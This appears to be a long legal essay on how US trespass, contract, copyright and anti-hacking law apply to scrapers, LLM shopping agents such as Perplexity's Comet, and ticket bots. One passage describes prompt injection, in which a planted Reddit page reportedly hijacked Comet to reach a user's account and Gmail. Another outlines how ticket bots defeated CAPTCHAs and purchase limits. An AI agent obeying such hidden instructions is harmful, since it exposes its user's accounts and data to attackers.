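X, the social network formerly called Twitter, ran into the same problem when it sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, scraping tools and access to proxy servers. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed the trespass claim in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024) because X had merely asserted harm to its servers. He would not assume that a scraper burdens a server more than a person with a browser does. A scraper may need only one of the dozens of files that a browser may need to display a page.

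That last point helps conventional scrapers more than some LLM agents, because an agent that works from screenshots of an ordinary browser has to load everything a human visitor would, including images. Even so, a platform would have to show that the extra visits slowed its system or took it out of use, and a ban on agents in its terms does not prove that.

### Who agrees to the terms when a bot visits?

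A site owner can claim breach of contract without showing any harm to the servers, but must show that there was a contract. US courts distinguish between two kinds of online agreement. In a click-wrap agreement, the visitor ticks a box or presses a button to accept the terms. In a browse-wrap agreement, the site owner posts a link to the terms and treats any use of the site as acceptance. Courts readily enforce click-wrap agreements, but they usually enforce browse-wrap agreements only if the visitor knew about the terms or could hardly have missed them.

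A scraper has no knowledge of its own, so courts look at what the people who run it knew. In Register.com v. Verio, the terms appeared only after the database had answered a query, and Verio argued that it could not have agreed to terms it hadn't yet seen. The appeals court accepted that this might excuse a first visit, but Verio came back every day and knew the terms. The judges compared it to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand, sees the price only on the way out, and then returns each day to take another without paying.

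Similar reasoning helped Ticketmaster. In 2003 the judge in Los Angeles ended its trespass claim for good but let a contract claim go forward, because there was evidence that Tickets.com knew about the site's terms and kept sending its program to the site.

A scraper that knows a site's terms breaches them only if they cover what it did. In January 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lost its contract case against Bright Data, which had accepted the terms of both services by holding accounts on them. Judge Edward Chen read those terms as governing only what people did as users, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had collected anything while logged in. In November 2022 the same judge had ruled for LinkedIn against the data company hiQ Labs, which had agreed to terms that clearly banned scraping.

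X's terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose." X argued that Bright Data had accepted them twice, by using the site and by opening an account, @bright_data, to promote its products. Like Meta, X did not claim that Bright Data had used the account to scrape. Alsup found the part of the claim about access to X's systems deficient because X had identified no damage from the way Bright Data got in. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* quotes him as saying that under California law a breach of contract "without damage is not actionable." On that reading, a contract claim over access alone can fail for lack of damage, much as a trespass claim can.

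Agreement to a platform's terms is easier to show when an LLM agent shops or bids, because the agent usually works through the account of a user who accepted those terms when opening it. A user who sends a buy-for-me agent to eBay is therefore probably breaking a contract. The toolmaker may not be, unless it accepted the terms itself. eBay would struggle to show a loss from an ordinary purchase on which it earned a fee, so it is more likely to suspend the account than to sue.

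An agent that visits a site without logging in is closer to Verio's robot. It may well read the site's terms, though, which Verio's robot could not meaningfully do. No US appeals court appears to have decided whether the agent's reading gives its user notice of the terms. Users may never learn which sites the agent visited, so it would be odd to treat them like Verio, whose staff knew the terms and ignored them. A site has a stronger case against the toolmaker once it has written to the toolmaker to object, as eBay did with Bidder's Edge.

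### Whether copyright law overrides the terms

Even clear terms that the scraper accepted may be unenforceable if they interfere with federal copyright law. The Copyright Act preempts (overrides) state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A court first asks whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers, as posts and web pages generally are. It then asks whether the state claim protects the same rights as copyright. The claim is not preempted if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, such as a broken promise or damage to a machine.

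Courts disagree about whether copyright law can bar a site's claim for breach of its terms. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, describes the split. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that copyright law barred a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius against Google. Many other courts think contracts and copyrights are too different for that, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, tends to agree with them.

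Alsup reasoned differently in X's case, finding that the terms got in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve with the Copyright Act. X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive license, which under copyright law does not let X stop other people from copying them. X was using its terms to claim that power anyway, while selling access to the same posts. In a passage that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes, he warned that X "would entrench its own private copyright system." Law360's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* (2024) reported that he let X file an amended complaint, so the case was not necessarily over.

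The current test is a suit that Reddit filed in a California state court in June 2025, accusing Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of scraping Reddit users' posts to train Claude. The claims included breach of contract and trespass to chattels, but not copyright infringement. Anthropic said it disagreed and would defend itself "vigorously," Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic had the case moved to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute.

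In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) goes through her reasons claim by claim. Reddit's agreement restricted scraping for commercial use, an obligation that copyright law does not impose. Reddit also accused Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards, misrepresenting what it was doing, and interfering with the privacy promises in Reddit's contracts with its users. Those promises have little to do with copying or distributing a work.

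Judge Thompson's order did not settle whether Reddit's User Agreement binds the companies, although it states that they "are contractually bound" by it, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026). She was only deciding which court should hear the case, and she relied on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Any doubt about whether the case belonged in federal court also counted in Reddit's favor. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain," though he agreed with the judge that the agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping.

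Anthropic then repeated the preemption argument in state court. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) describes nearly two hours of argument on August 12 before Judge Harold Kahn. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, thought Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy point but gave no hint of how he would rule. The trespass claim has a separate difficulty, because *Hamidi* binds the state court. Reddit alleges some 100,000 bot visits, about as many as Bidder's Edge's robot made in a day.

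Reddit has done less well on this point in another case. It sued Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi, mainly over circumvention, and in the summer of 2026 a federal court dismissed its claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court saw both claims as complaints about unauthorized copying and did not accept that bypassing a technical barrier made them different in kind. Thompson had allowed the same two types of claim to proceed against Anthropic, partly because of similar alleged conduct. Until an appeals court settles the matter, a site owner's chances depend a good deal on which judge hears the case and on how much of the complaint concerns something other than copying.

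A site's robots.txt file gives it limited legal protection. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that crawling a site against the file's instructions does not violate the federal ban on circumventing copyright protections, according to Barry Sookman's blog (2025). The file can still serve as notice that bots are unwelcome. Judge Whyte treated eBay's file as such notice when he held that Bidder's Edge had no permission to crawl the site.

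Preemption would probably not protect an agent that places orders. A clause against orders without human review restricts buying, which copyright law does not govern, whereas a clause against scraping restricts copying. So eBay's ban on buy-for-me agents may hold up better in court than X's ban on scraping, even if eBay has trouble proving a loss.

### Should the owner of a public site be able to shut bots out?

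Critics mainly object that these claims create property in facts. US copyright law leaves facts, such as auction prices and concert dates, free for anyone to use because Congress and the courts want others to build on them. Quilter argued that a site that can forbid robots from collecting facts indirectly gains a protection that copyright law deliberately withholds. Search engines depend on robots, and so do price comparison sites, which help shoppers but tend to annoy the sellers with the highest prices. Quilter thought nuisance law would suit the problem better because it lets a court weigh an activity's benefit against its harm.

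In 2001, when personal agents were mostly an idea, Fischer suspected that eBay's real aim was to hold off these programs, which would shop around for their users. Whyte had remarked that eBay's motion seemed partly a tactic to gain leverage in the license negotiations. Alsup began his order by quoting the Ninth Circuit's warning about "information monopolies." Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) complains of companies that wall off the open internet and "set up toll booths."

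Site owners reply that they pay for the servers and that opening a site to readers does not open it to every use. Quilter answered that owners can block robots themselves and should not expect courts to save them from having to keep up with the robots' technology. But eBay had tried blocking, and the proxies got around the blocks. Bright Data now sells proxy access, so blocking is probably harder than it was in 1999. Whyte was also concerned that, without an injunction, a company could use someone else's property for as long as it could drag out the lawsuit.

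Reddit also accuses Anthropic of training on its users' personal data without asking for their consent, and says it promised those users privacy protections that a scraper can ignore. Copyright law would not enforce those promises. Reddit also has a tactical reason to avoid copyright claims. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said that copyright claims are harder to prove and that state law gives Reddit "more levers." One difficulty is fair use, which is a defense to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract.

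*Hamidi* seems to get the balance about right on server load, because a site can sue over robots only if they actually slow it down, not merely because it dislikes them. The privacy argument deserves separate consideration because it concerns users' interests as well as the site's. The critics are most persuasive when a site's complaint is essentially that it isn't being paid for public information it did not write.

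Shopping agents take little information from a site and may bring it a sale. The worry with them is that a platform could decide which companies' agents its customers may use, including whether to allow one that also checks competitors' prices. eBay licensed a few aggregators and, in December 1999, sued one that would not accept its conditions. Its current terms let it do the same with agents.

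## Anti-hacking law: who enters a site when a bot logs in

A platform that cannot show that a bot strained its servers, or that a breach of contract cost it money, can still try suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. Amazon relied on the CFAA in November 2025 when it sued Perplexity over its shopping assistant.

Congress passed the first version of the anti-hacking law in 1984, when few people had connected to someone else's computer. Lawmakers worried about break-ins like the one in the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), in which the digital rights group and its allies backed Perplexity, quotes a House committee that compared the crime to "breaking and entering." Judges still return to that comparison when asked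 to apply the law to newer activities.

### What a CFAA claim needs

Under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, as Cooley sets it out, a company has to show that the defendant:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization, or by going beyond the access it was authorized to have,
3. and thereby obtained information
4. from a protected computer,
5. causing losses of at least $5,000 in total within a year.

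The fourth element rarely matters, because a protected computer includes any computer used in interstate commerce or communication, which covers practically every commercial website. The fifth matters more, although the sum is small, because only some losses count. The statute includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and repairing the system, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. Staff time spent investigating can qualify. Losing customers to a competitor generally doesn't count unless the site went down.

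Most disputes over bots concern the first two elements, which raise the separate questions of who accessed the computer and whose permission that person or company needed. If a customer gives her Amazon password to a shopping service and the service's own server logs in, the service has accessed Amazon, and a court must decide whether the customer's permission was enough. If she logs in herself and the service only advises her, the service has not accessed Amazon and needs nobody's permission. Until Amazon v. Perplexity, nearly all the argument was about permission.

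### Whose permission counts

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts and updates from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it accessed their Facebook accounts and sent promotional messages to their friends from those accounts. In 2008 Facebook wrote to Power telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power did not initially violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because it could reasonably have thought that its users' permission was enough. After Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, Power needed Facebook's permission too. Judge Susan Graber compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can eject him and ban him from returning, even though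 his friend gave him permission to open the box. Facebook met the CFAA's $5,000 loss requirement by counting the hours its employees spent investigating and responding to Power. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

Five years later the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. Under a broader reading of the law, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy might be a criminal.

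The majority described the test as "gates-up-or-down." The gate is up if someone may enter a system, or a particular part of it, and down if not. The justices left open whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or could also be a written rule. EFF argues in its brief that only getting past an authentication gate counts as a violation, which goes further than the Supreme Court did.

The Ninth Circuit then applied the idea to public web pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn sent a letter telling it to stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The court found that the CFAA probably did not apply, because a page that anyone can open has no gate and LinkedIn's letter could not create one. It said *Power Ventures* was different because Power had accessed data behind a login.

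hiQ still lost in the end. LinkedIn won on its contract claim, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts.

In the Ninth Circuit, a company probably doesn't need a site's permission under the CFAA to scrape public pages, but it does need permission to log in to its users' accounts once the site has objected.

### Ryanair v. Booking

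A company that pays someone else to scrape a site may itself be liable under the CFAA. Booking.com sold Ryanair tickets that it got through outside vendors, and the vendors, not Booking, used Ryanair's website. Ryanair required a login to book, and it sued Booking in federal court in Delaware. The judge let the case go ahead on the theory that a company can violate the CFAA by directing or inducing someone else's unauthorized access.

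In July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had induced a vendor to get into the login-protected part of Ryanair's site without authorization and with intent to defraud, and it put Ryanair's loss at exactly $5,000. In January 2025 the judge set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of the kind of loss the statute counts.

Booking therefore won in the trial court, but on a point about accounting. The result offers little reassurance to a company that hires a vendor to log in where it isn't welcome, because the next plaintiff may keep better records of what the intrusion cost.

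### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's product is a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The browser and the Assistant both run on the user's computer, while the AI models that decide what the Assistant should do run on Perplexity's servers. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks for a pack of batteries:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends it to the user's computer.
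2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers along with the user's request.
3. The servers work out the next step, such as clicking on a product, and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant clicks, and the browser asks Amazon for the next page.

These steps repeat until the Assistant has bought the batteries. Perplexity's servers never exchange messages with Amazon's. According to EFF's brief, the user's password stays on the user's device. After a login, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that lets Amazon recognize the customer on later visits. The browser stores and returns the cookie as any ordinary browser does.

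Amazon therefore receives requests from its customer's computer, with the customer's cookie. It could still tell an agent from a person if the browser disclosed the agent in its user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser. But Comet used the same string as Google Chrome.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not want Perplexity's agents in its store. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customer accounts, and within a day Perplexity released a new version that got past it, according to PPC Land's summary of the complaint in *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop on October 31, and sued a few days later. Perplexity answered on its blog that "[b]ullying is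 when large corporations use legal threats and intimidation to block innovation," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

### The injunction and the appeal

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, a distinction the court had also drawn in *Power Ventures*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes her ruling as extending that case to AI agents. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that she considered the question close.

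The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold pending the appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the hold on March 17, the day the ban was due to begin.

At the June hearing, the judges asked whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers at all, a question Chesney had mostly passed over. Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," which then goes in. Brittain's *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law* also quotes Tung's remark that "[m]uch of this case turns on the proper analogy."

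### Why the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the visitor

The panel ruled for Perplexity on August 4, 2026. Judge Milan Smith, writing for all three judges, started from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of one. He reasoned that Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

Amazon's better argument was that Perplexity had entered through the Assistant, since Perplexity's servers directed where the Assistant went. Smith rejected that too. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. "However advanced" the Assistant is at present, he wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The user accessed Amazon with the tool's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not "by themselves" amount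 to entry by Perplexity.

Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle whose tool it is. Power's software was also a tool, and nobody doubted that Power was using it. The question is harder for the Assistant because the user sets the goal and Perplexity's servers choose each click. In Tung's analogy, the user hands over the key and waits outside. The facts fit somewhat better with a shopper who keeps the key in her own pocket and walks around the store with an adviser on the phone, although this adviser also moves her hands.

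Smith had to deal with two earlier cases. In *Power Ventures*, the court focused on permission and largely assumed that Power had accessed Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge found that a browser extension wasn't accessing Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to its users' browsers. The Assistant does more than collect what arrives, so it falls somewhere between the two. The panel thought neither case was a perfect match.

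Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applies even in civil suits under the CFAA, because the CFAA is also a criminal law. Smith added that if Perplexity were breaking in, customers who asked it to shop for them might be criminally liable for helping, and he doubted that Congress had wanted that.

The ruling is less convincing on California's own anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). The CDAFA also covers someone who *causes* a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access, quoted in EFF's brief, includes to "instruct, cause input to, cause output from" a computer. When Perplexity's server sends the Assistant a command to press the buy button and the browser sends Amazon an order, Perplexity has arguably caused input to Amazon's computer. The panel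 agreed that the state definition was broader but held that the inquiry was still about "the person accessing or causing the access," and that this person was the user. It didn't really explain why the user and Perplexity couldn't both be the cause. California's courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a California statute, so another platform might do better in state court.

Amazon also failed on the other parts of the injunction test. The panel found its claim that agents made shopping on Amazon worse too abstract, partly because users who chose the Assistant would blame it rather than Amazon. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges also thought Amazon had offered only limited evidence of a cybersecurity risk. They concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

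Smith kept the ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," he wrote. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or whether a toolmaker with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site. It said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. ZwillGen points out that the judges did not need to decide two other elements of the CFAA claim, authorization and the $5,000 loss.

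On August 18 Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to Chesney's court, where Amazon can try to build a fuller record about how much Perplexity controls. A trespass claim would still require proof of real harm to the servers under California law.

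### Amazon's objections

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves so that it can decide whether to let them in. In a public statement, it compared Comet with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which act openly and accept it when a restaurant or an airline declines to take part.

Amazon's security concern is also real. An LLM agent reads a web page and its user's instructions as one stream of text, so someone who hides instructions in the page can sometimes take control of the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, describes how Brave, a rival browser company, demonstrated this on Comet. A user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page that contained planted instructions, and the attacker got access to the user's Perplexity account and to email from their Gmail. On Amazon, a seller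 might try hiding instructions in a product photo. In its October demand, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was disguising the agent and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage such risks.

The blogger is not persuaded that this justifies a lawsuit, because all browsers have security flaws and Amazon does not sue their makers. The blogger adds that Amazon also has a more self-interested reason to object, since an agent can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display. Perplexity made the same point, saying that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

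Browsers have long included each other's names when identifying themselves, because websites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognize. Chrome's user-agent string, for example, mentions Mozilla and Safari. This reasonably explains why Comet would present itself as Chrome, but not why Perplexity wouldn't add a signal for when the Assistant is in control, as Amazon wanted. Amazon had also repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove the Amazon store from Comet altogether, so Perplexity probably expected Amazon to use the signal to block the Assistant.

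### The civil-liberties case

The groups that backed Perplexity were mostly worried about the case's effect on others. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, described journalists and researchers who study platforms with tools that work much like Comet. The Markup, a news organization, built a browser that let volunteers share what Facebook and YouTube were showing them. New York University researchers made a browser extension that let Facebook users report the political ads they saw, and Meta threatened the researchers with legal action.

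If a platform can make using such a tool count as hacking by sending a letter, it can threaten people who investigate it with prosecution. The brief cites a survey of 167 researchers which found that over 100 studies of X had stalled, changed course or ended. More than half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit. EFF's brief adds that password managers and screen readers for blind users also change how people interact with a site, and a site might object to those too.

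This seems a stronger argument than Amazon's on the narrow question of whether Comet's behavior is hacking. Amazon can close accounts, improve its blocks or sue for breach of contract without making anyone a criminal. But the ACLU's brief seems to conflict with *Power Ventures*. The brief argues that a service with the user's consent "stands in the user's shoes," and that a cease-and-desist letter should not decide who has committed a crime. Power had its users' consent, and the Ninth Circuit still held it liable because it kept accessing Facebook after receiving such a letter.

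The panel avoided that conflict by deciding only who accessed Amazon. It agreed with the ACLU and EFF that the user is the one who acts, but did not rule on their arguments about permission. A browser extension on a volunteer's own computer now looks fairly safe under the CFAA, at least in the western states, but a university is still at risk if its server logs in to volunteers' accounts after the platform has told it to stop.

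### What happens to the user

In comments on a post by the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), the law professor Eric Goldman raised the possibility that Amazon can now accuse the user of hacking if the user is the one who accesses the site. The claim would be weak against an ordinary customer, because her account and password give her access and *Power Ventures* held that breaking terms of use is not hacking by itself. She would be at greater legal risk if Amazon closed her account and told her not to return, and she opened another one to keep using the agent.

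Amazon also couldn't easily use Ryanair's theory to hold Perplexity liable for inducing its users to break in, because there is no break-in if the customer is allowed to enter her own account. For most purchases, then, the ruling leaves nobody liable for hacking, rather than shifting liability from the toolmaker to the user. That is probably right when a customer is buying batteries with her own money.

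Contract claims are different because the user agreed to Amazon's terms. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, according to its complaint, but Perplexity decides how Comet identifies itself. A customer can therefore breach the terms because of a setting she has never seen and cannot change. As with eBay's buyers, she is more likely to lose her account than to lose a lawsuit, but losing the account could still hurt someone with years of orders and digital purchases on it.

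Even working out what happened may be difficult. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, notes that the records may be split between the user's device and account and the AI provider's systems. A customer who says she never asked for a purchase may need Perplexity's logs to prove it.

### Agents that run in the toolmaker's cloud

ChatGPT Agent does much the same job as Comet, but its browser runs on OpenAI's machines, which contact Amazon's servers when it opens an Amazon page. The first half of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning therefore doesn't apply to it, because that half relied on the toolmaker's computers not communicating with the platform.

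The toolmaker could still rely on the second half and argue that the user accesses the site through a tool that happens to be in a data center. Goldman's comments mention a copyright case that would help. Cablevision, a cable company, offered customers a video recorder housed on its own premises, and in 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. In 2014 the Supreme Court was less receptive to Aereo, which rented out tiny television antennas over the internet and also said it only supplied equipment. Both cases were about copyright, so neither would bind a court applying the CFAA.

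An agent's user decides less than someone who presses a record button. She may ask for "a good used camera" and leave every later choice to the toolmaker's model. Goldman also cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case that the maker of ticket-buying software lost, as a sign that courts may look closely at how a toolmaker helps.

If a court decides that a cloud toolmaker has accessed the site, it must then take up the permission question that the panel never reached, and the older rulings apply again:

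| Program | Whose computer contacts the platform? | Behind a login? | Likely position under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| hiQ's scraper | hiQ's | no | probably lawful |
| Power's aggregator | Power's | yes | unlawful once Facebook objected |
| Comet's Assistant | the user's | yes | the user accesses the site, so Perplexity is probably not liable |
| Cloud agent on public pages | the toolmaker's | no | probably lawful, as with hiQ |
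| Cloud agent in a user's account | the toolmaker's | yes | undecided, but closest to Power |

Toolmakers should worry about the last row, because a company that logs in to customers' accounts from its own machines after the platform has told it to stop is doing most of what Power did. The platform would still have to prove its $5,000 loss, but Facebook did that by counting staff time. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers conclude that toolmakers should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

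It makes some sense for liability to depend on whether the browser runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, although Amazon's pages receive the same clicks and hidden instructions can fool the agent either way. With Comet, the login stays on the user's computer, and she can watch the Assistant work and close the window. A cloud toolmaker may hold live sessions for thousands of accounts at once, so one intruder could reach them all, which is closer to what Congress worried about in 1984.

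The browser's location is a worse guide to who enters a site when nobody is watching the browser. A user could leave Comet running at home overnight, told to check prices every hour and buy whatever looks like a bargain. The requests would still come from her computer, and on the panel's first point Perplexity would still not have entered Amazon. But Perplexity's servers would be choosing the pages and the purchases while she slept. The panel expressly left room for a different answer where the toolmaker has more control, without saying how much control would be enough.

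## Ticket bots: a law against getting round purchase limits

A ticket bot takes scarce seats before other people can buy them, whereas a shopping agent that buys batteries on Amazon doesn't stop anyone else from buying batteries. Most of the harm from ticket bots therefore falls on fans, who have no contract with the bot's operator and no servers that the bot could strain. Prosecutors and ticket sellers used laws on fraud, hacking and copyright against ticket bots until Congress passed a statute aimed at them in 2016.

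### How a ticket bot beats a sale

One of the fullest accounts of a ticket bot comes from a criminal case. Wiseguy Tickets bought seats and sold them to brokers, who resold them to the public. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010), it acquired more than 1.5 million tickets and made over $25 million. The indictment describes roughly this routine:

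1. Before a sale, Wiseguy set up thousands of email addresses, as many as 150 credit cards, and thousands of internet addresses that were out of sequence, so that they would not look like one company's.
2. The moment the sale opened, its bots made thousands of connections to the seller's site.
3. The site showed each visitor a CAPTCHA, a test that asks for distorted letters to be retyped. The bots answered in a fraction of a second, using character-recognition software and a database of earlier answers. They even made occasional mistakes, as a person would.
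4. The bots then seized blocks of good seats, which nobody else could buy in the meantime.
5. Wiseguy's employees looked through the seats, bought the best and released the rest.

For a Bruce Springsteen concert in July 2008, Wiseguy got nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on public sale.

Prestige Entertainment, a later broker, could hold seats for longer because its bots replaced expired reservations faster than any person could, according to a complaint by Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller. Prestige also used "CAPTCHA farms," where overseas workers solve the tests for a small wage, according to the law firm Proskauer. Ticketmaster estimated that Prestige placed 313,528 orders through 9,047 fake accounts between January 2015 and September 2016. Prestige often took 30 to 40% of the available seats for a performance of the musical *Hamilton*.

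All this took about six million requests, an average of some 9,400 a day, less than a tenth of the daily number that Bidder's Edge's robot sent to eBay. The requests were presumably concentrated around the times when sales opened, but Ticketmaster's system kept working. California's rule is that a trespass must damage or impair the computer, so Ticketmaster would have struggled to win a trespass claim based on server load.

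### The Wiseguy prosecution

In 2010 prosecutors charged Kenneth Lowson and three others at Wiseguy with wire fraud and violating the CFAA. The defendants argued that they had at most broken the ticket sites' terms, which is a breach of contract and not a crime.

Judge Katharine Hayden refused to dismiss the case. Her opinion in *United States v. Lowson*, which the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2013) reprinted for a later appeal, depends on a distinction between contract-based and code-based restrictions. Someone who ignores a written rule against bots breaks a contract, whereas someone who defeats a CAPTCHA or gets round a block on their internet address also bypasses a restriction built into the code. The indictment alleged both, and Hayden wanted to hear the evidence before deciding whether the two were really separate.

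The fraud charges had a different weakness, because wire fraud requires a scheme to take property and Wiseguy had paid for its tickets. Prosecutors argued that Wiseguy had deprived the sellers of their goodwill and of their right to decide whom to sell to. Hayden left that question for trial too. Prosecutors would have an easier time today, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone who obtains property through an important lie can be guilty even without meaning to leave the victim worse off.

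The main defendants pleaded guilty, so there was no trial. Pollstar's *Wiseguys Get Probation* reports that Lowson and his co-owner Kristofer Kirsch each received two years' probation and 300 hours of community service, and that Lowson forfeited $1.2 million. Joel Stevenson, the chief programmer, got a year's probation for a misdemeanor. At the sentencing, Hayden called probation a just sentence in a complex case and stressed that the case was about "e-commerce."

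### Ticketmaster v. Prestige

Ticketmaster wrote to Prestige in May 2015, listing suspicious purchases and 47 fake email addresses, and told it to stop violating Ticketmaster's rights. Prestige carried on, and Ticketmaster sued in October 2017.

In January 2018, Judge Otis Wright dismissed the hacking claim because Ticketmaster's letter had not withdrawn Prestige's permission to use the site. In May, in *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. Prestige Entertainment West, Inc*, he let an amended version go ahead. He still accepted that Prestige could use the site as an ordinary customer, but he now read the letter as setting conditions specifically for Prestige, so Prestige exceeded its permitted access whenever it bought tickets with a bot. He relied on *Power Ventures*, where Facebook's letter had a similar effect.

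That reasoning looks weaker since *Van Buren*. If Prestige is allowed to access the site, a ban on bots seems to restrict how it uses the site, not whether it may enter. Ticketmaster would now do better to rely on its CAPTCHA and the software that automatically blocked suspicious purchases, since those are closer to barriers to access.

Wright also allowed a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Ticketmaster's purchase pages are copyrighted, and the CAPTCHA kept programs away from them. The claim fits the statute's wording, though Prestige wanted the seats rather than the pages. Ticketmaster also made a copyright claim against the bot's developers, arguing that they could not have built such an effective bot without copying Ticketmaster's code. Wright found this plausible enough to let the claim proceed.

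None of these theories reached trial. The developer, Fast Software Solutions, accepted a permanent injunction in November 2018, and Prestige accepted one in July 2019, according to Proskauer's *Ticketmaster Reaches Settlement with Ticket Broker over Unauthorized Use of Automated Bots*.

### What the BOTS Act prohibits

The *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* became law that December, after the purchases in the Prestige case. It contains two prohibitions.

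The first makes it illegal for "any person" to circumvent a "security measure, access control system, or other technological ..." on a website or online service. The measure counts only if the ticket issuer uses it to enforce a posted purchase limit or to protect its posted rules on the order in which people buy. A CAPTCHA or an automatic block on a fifth ticket can qualify. If a site states a limit of four and does nothing to enforce it, a buyer who takes five has broken the site's rule but arguably hasn't circumvented a measure.

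The second prohibition covers selling, or offering to sell, tickets obtained in this way. It applies to a seller who took part directly in the circumvention, was able to control it, or knew or should have known how the tickets were obtained. A broker who buys 200 seats held under 50 different names from a stranger can't avoid the law by not asking how the stranger got them.

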